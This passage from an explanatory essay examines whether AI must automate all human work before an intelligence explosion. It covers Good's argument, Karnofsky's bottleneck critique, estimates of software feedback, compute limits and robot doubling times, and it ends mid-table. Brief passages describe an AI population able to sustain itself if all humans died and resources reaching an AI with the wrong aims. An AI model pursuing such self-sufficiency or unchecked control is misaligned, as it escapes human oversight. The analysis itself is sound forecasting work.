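# Whether AI Could Automate All Human Work, and Whether an Intelligence Explosion Requires It

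## What full automation and an intelligence explosion mean

Full automation means that machines can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI improving the inputs to AI. Writers on the future of AI often discuss the two together, which raises the questions of whether machines can do everything people do and whether they must be able to before a takeoff can happen. A takeoff is the period in which AI capability or economic output moves from its ordinary growth rate to a much faster one.

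Full automation and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. AI might improve very quickly while people still bathe the frail and repair roofs, or machines might take over nearly all work over a century without any takeoff. But people have linked the two since at least 1959, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that there would be an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He expected machines to then take over science and technology, and wrote that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work".

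### Tasks, occupations and "every"

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a drafted contract or a changed dressing. An occupation is a set of tasks, which are often very different from one another. A care worker lifts and washes people, keeps records, notices when someone has stopped eating and talks to worried relatives. A machine could take over half of these tasks without eliminating the occupation.

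The best-known attempt to define "every task" comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

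Respondents put the automation of all tasks and the automation of all occupations about seventy years apart, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. In the next round, sent out in December 2024, the gap was still 56 years, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why. It may be a framing effect, or it may matter that respondents had to think about surgeons and truck drivers before they answered the question about all occupations. Whatever the cause, a date for "full automation" means little unless the reader knows which question the forecaster was answering.

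The jury exception is also broader than it seems. If two quarrelling neighbours want a human mediator, being human may be the sort of advantage that survey respondents were supposed to ignore. Machines could then meet the definition even if every mediator kept their job.

These puzzles involve three conditions that are easy to confuse: a machine can do a task, it can do the task more cheaply than a person, and people allow it and choose it for the task. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, includes examples of the gaps between these conditions. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a university campus to see delivery robots from a company called Starship. The wheeled boxes successfully brought people lunch at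 four miles an hour. The company had since become far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee was not sure exactly why, but he guessed that repairs and human upkeep reduced already thin margins, which would mean the robots could do the job but were not clearly cheaper than people. Waymo's driverless taxis face a different delay. Lee said the technology basically works, but the company still needs years to build vehicles and win regulatory approval.

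Full automation, as defined above, requires ability and low cost but not adoption. A takeoff requires all three for whichever tasks drive it, because a capable machine adds nothing to research or output if nobody uses it.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic statement of the intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

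Good's argument requires machines to do only intellectual work, not to carry bricks or calm frightened patients. In his earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the main machines come first and then design "low-grade robots" so efficient that they cause unemployment. In this account, full automation is a result of the explosion, not part of its cause. By "explosive" he meant there far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. He also gave a date, "for what it is worth", of 1978.

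The argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve. Even if a machine could design a better one, the design might take a long time, and the next one might take longer. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or may have to wait for an experiment. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raised a similar possibility, suggesting that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

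In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide Good's loop into one that runs through software and others that run through chip design and manufacture. They use "intelligence explosion" for any case in which such loops make AI capabilities progress very fast. They set no threshold because they think any particular speed would be fairly arbitrary. Their usage is a little looser than the definition at the head of this section, since they would also count a large one-off jump in the pace of progress without further acceleration.

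### Capability and output are different quantities

AI capability is what AI systems can do. Researchers track it with test scores or with "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The two are measured in different units and limited by different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore treats progress in AI capabilities, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" as separate subjects. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth of physical output as robots and factories build more robots and factories.

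AI capability could rise sharply within months while economic output barely changed. A model that proves new theorems may still be unable to do physical work such as helping someone out of bed, and firms take time to reorganise around even a useful new tool. Output could also grow without gains in capability. As Davidson and colleagues note, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if raw materials allow, and this growth would continue even if the robots never became more capable.

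How much work machines must take over before a takeoff depends on whether the takeoff is in AI capability or economic output. The tasks that count for capability are those that improve AI, while the tasks that count for output are those that produce what people buy. Home care, for example, is part of economic output but contributes little to improving AI.

### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because AI might enormously speed up science and technology. Karnofsky (2021) then criticized his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He granted that the dramatic consequences would follow if AI could automate everything that scientific and technological progress needs. But if AI could automate only 99% of it, the remaining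 1% could "bottleneck" everything else, and growth would be far lower than the series implied. For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance.

Some arithmetic, which is not in his post, makes the worry more exact. Suppose a research process runs as a sequence of steps. Let *h* be the share of its time that goes to steps machines cannot speed up, and let machines make all the other steps *s* times faster. The whole process then runs

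1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast as before. However large *s* becomes, the result never exceeds 1/*h*. If the stubborn steps take 1% of the time, research can go up to a hundred times faster, which most people would be content to call an explosion. If they are 1% of the steps but take 20% of the time, as a long safety trial might, the ceiling is a factor of five. "Automating 99%" has no definite effect until someone says 99% of what. At a true 100%, *h* is zero and this ceiling disappears.

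Karnofsky raised two more difficulties. First, even fully automated research might have to wait for real-world experiments to finish, and that delay belongs in *h* even though no person causes it. Second, the expert forecasts he relied on used the "every task better and more cheaply" wording. AI that literally met that description should be enough for a productivity explosion, but the respondents may have pictured something weaker, or a machine with human intellect that people do not instinctively trust with certain jobs. This suspicion is reasonable given a story Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. A panel moderator asked whether AI that "can do everything humans can do" was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but Cotra did not. She complained that the idea of human-level AI has become watered down as it has become mainstream.

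He conceded that his own criticism was "about right as stated". His conclusions do need extreme automation, with people keeping only a small and limited set of tasks, and he had not spelled out how each remaining activity would speed up. But he argued that extreme automation need not reach the whole economy. It might be enough, he suggested, for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each of these supports the others, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively. That alone could put dangerous quantities of them within reach of an AI with the wrong aims.

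This usefully narrows the question from what fraction of all jobs machines can do to whether some small group of activities can run without outside help. Hairdressing is no longer relevant, and apparently neither are care and mediation. But the group may be larger than it looks, because "mining and manufacturing robots" covers a vast amount of varied manual work. Lee argued in the debate with Cotra that on many tasks a robot might do 99% of the work and still need a person on the spot for the rest, and that if the resource comes from a mine in Chile, the person has to be in Chile. Karnofsky expected closer study to support him, partly because of the narrower scope and partly because he had talked to many people and judged how much sense they were making. He said this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities can be automated.

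### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Full automation is an end point, and much may happen before machines reach it. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds along the way. They rest on a thought experiment about how much a sector's output would fall if it lost all its people, or if it lost its machines instead.

If nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and 100% of the harvest would be lost, as it would have been in the year 1000. If farmers kept working but lost their machines, yields would probably drop by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines are complements. A harvest needs both the driver and the combine, so the same grain counts towards both losses. The losses would have to add up to exactly 100% only if people worked one set of fields and machines another, with neither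 helping the other.

Let *Y* be output with people and machines together, *M* output with machines alone, and *P* output with people alone. Removing people reduces output by a fraction 1 − *M*/*Y*, and removing machines reduces it by a fraction 1 − *P*/*Y*.

| Threshold | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 | Machines alone can just keep the sector going, however badly |
| Parity | *M* > *P* | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
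| Supremacy | *M* > *Y* | Output would rise if the people left |

Computers have reached supremacy in chess. On their own, they win more games per dollar than teams of a human and a computer. A team can still draw with a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but then the human contributes nothing.

Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds, since people may still be much better at many of the subtasks. Cotra had earlier defined AI research as fully automated when firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places this threshold somewhat beyond parity. Adequacy can be surprisingly demanding, because if machines cannot do one indispensable task at all, the loss stays at 100% however well they do the others. A sector that meets Karnofsky's 99% condition might therefore not even be adequate.

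In AI research, for example, it is hard to tell from outside whether these thresholds have been reached. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of their research entirely to AI. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, and a figure from OpenAI's research organisation of 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Both figures come from the companies, and they measure how much work AI does, not what would happen if the people left. Cotra thought that teams of AI agents left alone would get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Anyone is unlikely to test this, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it.

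### Two test cases and four positions

A care worker is helping a woman with dementia move from her bed to a chair. The worker rolls her onto her side, brings her legs over the edge, sits her up, and waits in case she is dizzy. Halfway to standing, the woman grips the bed rail. She no longer recognises the worker, who lets her sit, talks to her about her son for a minute, and tries again with a hand under each arm. A hoist can supply the force, but the rest of the task is judging when to use it on someone who bruises easily and may be refusing to be moved.

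Two neighbours disagree about a fence. One has replaced it, and the other says the new one stands forty centimetres over the line. A survey might settle the measurement, but the quarrel now includes a felled tree and a remark somebody made at a party. A mediator hears each neighbour separately and then brings them together, and they agree that the fence will stay and that its owner will plant a new tree. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, she can't impose an agreement. This one works because both neighbours accept it, which they may have done partly because of who the mediator was.

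Three of the four main positions in the debate concern how much machines must take over before a takeoff. The first is that automating AI research is enough, since better algorithms could drive a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The second is that machines must also take over the production of chips, energy and robots. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the most demanding version, an AI population that could sustain itself and grow with no people alive. The third is that growth in output can become explosive only when machines do most of the work in the economy, because the work they cannot do will limit total output. The fourth position is that some work will stay with people, either because machines cannot do it well enough or because other people will not accept it from machines.

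## The view that automating AI research is enough

AI research is done on computers. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, tests it on chips in a data centre, studies the result and decides what to try next. If AI could do every step, a company could run a very large staff of AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Better software would let the same chips run more researchers, or cleverer ones, which would improve the software again. This could happen while nurses, mediators and builders all kept their jobs.

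Eth and Davidson (2025) make this case in detail in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* By "software" they mean everything about an AI system except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools people build around a model. They imagine AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it could then run many copies at once. They estimated that this would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies for the frontier models of early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years.

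The number of AI systems may overstate how much research they can do. The first systems able to do AI research might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expected this gap to shrink fast, because they estimated that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was halving about every six months.

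### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve AI through hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe a software loop, a chip technology loop in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop in which AI and robots make more of them.

| Loop | Work that machines must take over | Main delay | Odds that this loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
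| Software | All research at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | All research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, from the mines onwards | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

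The odds are rough guesses at how likely progress would be to keep accelerating once machines did all the work in a feedback loop. They don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles, or for how likely machines are to get that far.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table and to keep running together, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion requires machines to replace only the research staff of AI companies. An "AI-technology" explosion also requires them to replace the chip industry's researchers, and the odds of acceleration rise to about 75%. A full-stack explosion, the only kind that needs robots, also requires machines to do all the physical labour of chip production, and the odds rise to about 90%.

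An intelligence explosion driven only by automated AI research requires the least automation, but it is also the least certain to continue. Its advantage is speed. AI companies can generate their own training data and observe their own workflows, whereas much knowledge about making chips passes from master to apprentice, and chip experiments happen in the physical world. Even if AI took over chip design and software research on the same day, the software could improve several times before the first new chips arrived.

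### The condition for acceleration

Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress speeds up only if the research staff grows faster than the difficulty does. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs.

If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the one before, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

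The general rule depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research that anyone has ever done on the problem. If *S* is the level of software and *E* is cumulative effort, then *S* grows in proportion to *E* to the power *r*. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software also doubles the research staff, which halves the time that a given amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore takes

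2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. The result is below 1, and progress accelerates, whenever *r* is above 1. At *r* = 2 each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.8 it takes about 1.19 times as long.

If the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would be complete in about three and a half months. This is impossible in practice because there is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of chips can run, and *r* must fall towards zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above human ability.

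At *r* = 0.8 there is no explosion, but software would still become 64 times better in under ten months. If progress starts fast enough, it could be hard to distinguish from an explosion for most of the first year, even if it is slowing down.

The formula also assumes that a hundred researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for a hundred months. In practice the hundred would duplicate some of each other's work, which would make both the acceleration and the slowdown milder.

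### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for a fully automated research staff, so Eth and Davidson use data on human researchers. They compare how often software efficiency doubled with how often research effort doubled over the same period. They consider image recognition the most relevant case, and the research group Epoch AI estimated its *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other cases were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

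These figures cover efficiency alone. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after a model's main training could as much as double *r*, and that new abilities could plausibly do the same. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips grew throughout the historical record but would not grow in a software explosion. They reluctantly put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that puts *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

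The evidence makes a software explosion a serious possibility but does little to settle whether one would happen. The central estimates of *r* are close to 1, and each of the adjustments, made largely by judgement, is big enough to move *r* across 1.

### Whether better software can replace more chips

The largest of those judgements concerns experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million brilliant researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this constraint is.

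Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ between researchers and computing power is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the stock of chips caps how much research can be done. In that case, an explosion would require software progress to speed up further software progress so strongly that even a fixed human staff could set one off, which they find fairly implausible.

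Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and the firms' response shows how far they could substitute one for the other. Using raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Using the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models, they estimated σ at about zero, which nearly rules one out. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive, even though chips got cheaper.

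The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and these data are not enough to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate based on large experiments could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. Even the 2024 ratio is doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may use different categories, but the first has OpenAI using more computing for training than for research, and the second has the reverse.

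Small experiments can probably teach researchers a lot about larger models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and tireless automated researchers could catch bugs before a run and stop it as soon as they had their answer.

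The best reason for doubt is that past progress may have depended on growth in chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others in which software efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With chips fixed, researchers might stop finding the new ideas that come with each increase in scale. But they may have looked for ideas that suit large scales because they expected scale to grow, and they might look for other kinds if they had to. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test this by randomly varying how much labour and computing power each team gets, though they admit this would be expensive.

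Training time is a smaller obstacle. If the first new model takes two months to train and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into twenty months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But a company must use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, which leaves less for improving the models.

### Research tasks that resist automation

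The condition *r* > 1 assumes that AI can do all of the research. But Karnofsky's hard-to-automate 1% could lie within AI research, perhaps in judging which questions deserve a year's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption and models people as always keeping some share of research tasks, a share that shrinks as AI improves.

Progress here consists of improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people soon limit research, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of automated research labour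 and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research.

That ceiling can be surprisingly high. If people keep a share *h* of the tasks, the most that research can reach, even with unlimited computing power, is

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, a human share of 10% allows research to grow to about 370 times its original amount. If the tasks could not make up for one another at all, the ceiling would be ten.

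Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

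If the model is right, a software explosion doesn't require full automation even of AI research. But the 49% figure is probably too generous. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is the constraint Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Its capability estimate also relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Some research tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons, such as having no clear test of success, and the estimate would be too optimistic for those.

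### Whether skill at research carries over

An AI that rapidly improves AI may not improve at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce goods and services. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only the narrow capabilities. This supports the view that an intelligence explosion doesn't require automating jobs such as nursing or mediation first.

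AI is most likely to improve fastest at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and easily. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster, and it can verify many mathematical proofs. A mediator who brings two angry neighbours into the same room may not know for months whether that was wise, so a machine would have little feedback to practise with. Progress on easily checked tasks could still help with other work. For example, a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any kind of work.

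Progress can be just as uneven inside AI research. If AI improves the efficiency of only one of the processes needed to train a model, the others will limit overall progress, much as Karnofsky's 1% would. Some improvements are also limited, since code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

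They point to a METR test that looks like a small-scale spurt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements early on, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence.

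### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

The laboratories report large effects from using AI in their own research. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

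These numbers measure how much the companies use AI and how well it does on particular tasks, not how much faster AI improves as a result. Productivity estimates come closer to measuring that, but they rely mostly on people's impressions. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such impressions need to be checked against measurements. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI tools on experienced open-source developers and found that the tools reduced their productivity.

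Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to ask whether the feedback is already "self-sustaining", meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. Doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must at least double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

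The actual return seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff are right about the fourfold gain, each point has been worth about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

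That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The same paper cites another estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If we use that estimate and leave everything else unchanged, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated return. But if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure might imply, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

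The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is rising. In a note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose". They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fade, but do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and write that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

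## The view that automating chips, energy and robots is enough

Even the fastest software intelligence explosion would leave the world with the same chips, power stations and robots it had before. A takeoff in physical output needs machines that can make more of all three. These machines would have to take over mining, metalworking, construction, electricity supply and chip manufacture, but they would not have to care for frail people or settle disputes between neighbours. Karnofsky gave an early form of this view when he listed technologies that might be enough, from solar panels to mining robots.

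On this view, labour limits growth because an economy can manufacture machines but not workers. A country that doubled its factories this year would have nobody to staff the new ones. If robots and AI could do the work, the economy could manufacture its labour too. It could then put its output into more mines, factories and robots, and grow as fast as the whole system could copy itself.

### AI that could outlive people

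In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the most complete version of such a system, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. She defines it as AI systems and their supporting chips, power supply, factories and robots, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The machines would first have to keep themselves running by repairing power lines and replacing worn-out parts. They might make their first extra copies by using existing chips more efficiently. After that they would need new chips, which would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, printing circuits on the wafers, building data centers for the finished chips and finding electricity to run them. Over many doublings they would run short of one material after another, and Cotra thinks they would have to discover new science to overcome the shortages.

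To meet Cotra's definition, AI must be doing the work, not just able to do it. If AI could operate the robots in a power station but people still did the job, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, because it might not manage to build the robots in time after the people died. But she expects the AI industry to adopt the technology within a couple of years of it becoming good enough, since AI companies and chip makers already want to automate their own work. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

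Her definition sets no minimum speed, so a machine population that took a century to double would meet it. An explosion in physical output could also begin while people still did some of the repairs. How fast output could grow depends on how long the machines take to copy themselves.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) made a first attempt at estimating that number in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of copies, whereas a company that had trained a powerful AI could copy it much faster.

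In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so no new robots are needed. A worker wears a camera and a microphone, and an AI system watches the job and advises on each step. Other systems reorganise the factory and coordinate its workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI takes over desk jobs. The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round to about ten. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this tenfold gain could come within a few years.

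The estimate is generous. The factor for workers assumes that AI could raise the average person to a level that one or two workers in a thousand reach today. The factor for firms comes from studies comparing top firms with average ones, but some of the top firms' advantage comes from better equipment, which advice cannot supply. The final doubling is the most doubtful, because twice as many workers produce twice as much only if they also have twice as many tools and machines.

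In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together the factories could reproduce everything in the set, though no single robot would build a copy of itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to be more efficient once factories no longer have to accommodate people.

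The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger structures. Small things can copy themselves quickly: some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as a rough upper limit on the speed of an industrial explosion. These organisms show that matter can reproduce that fast, but Davidson and Hadshar concede that such simple organisms may be too limited to rebuild an economy.

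### How long robots would take to double

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take once robots could build more robots with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control them.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could double in number is to compare the value they add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that goes into new factories, the number of factories doubles in a year. Davidson and Hadshar give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of physical capital for US manufacturing in 2022, which implies a doubling time of about two years.

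Those "billions" must be a misprint for trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion (about $2.7 trillion), using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US government's national-accounts agency. The capital figure also makes sense only in trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by the researcher Damon Binder, puts the equipment and structures held by all US private industry at about $27 trillion. The misprint does not affect the doubling time because the same error in both numbers cancels out.

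Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two years. Factories take time to build, and about half the cost of new capital is human labour, but automated factories could also run all night. Skilful AI management might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to roughly a year or less. That last adjustment accounts for most of the reduction, and it is a judgement. But the simple ratio ignores compounding. If each new machine started work at once, capital that grew by 50% a year would double in about 1.4 years, not two, before any allowance for wear.

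The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night might do three times as much, and good AI direction might double that again, so its work would be worth

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

Humanoid robots cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make. A $100,000 robot that earns $240,000 a year would earn back its cost in five months. If all its earnings went into new robots, the robot population would seem at first to double in five months.

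But the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because manufacturers normally spread a factory's cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubled quickly, production would soon use up existing factory capacity and require new factories, whose cost would have to be recovered within one doubling. If that cost is normally spread over ten years, a one-year doubling multiplies the factory part of the robot's price by ten, and a two-year doubling multiplies it by five. Davidson and Hadshar think robots could pay for themselves with a two-year doubling, since they would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times, but their conclusion still holds, because the factory accounts for only part of the $100,000.

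Building faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks to build one. Together these problems lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI could replace the human designers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They put less weight on this method than on the comparison with factories.

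The paper's main text says a doubling might take "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Either would be fast, though with some precedent for single products, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high. An industrial explosion would require the whole supply chain behind the product to grow at the same pace.

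Doubling times could also shorten as manufacturers learn. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and the first doubling took a year, there would be three doublings of a year each, then three of six months, then three of three months, and so on. Any number of doublings would fit into six years. Davidson and Hadshar warn that this requires factories, machines and infrastructure to get cheaper along with the robots.

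### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

Input-output tables can show, at least in principle, whether the rest of the supply chain would keep up, which a payback time cannot. They record what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and the column for aircraft lists the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. After the Second World War, US military planners used it to study how fast industry could switch to making arms.

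A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, and its ore and labour are free. Each machine in the steelworks produces two tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine factory uses two tonnes of steel a year to produce one new machine. The economy has 100 machines, and its growth depends on how it divides them between the steelworks and the factory.

| Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine factory | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines |
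|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 160 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

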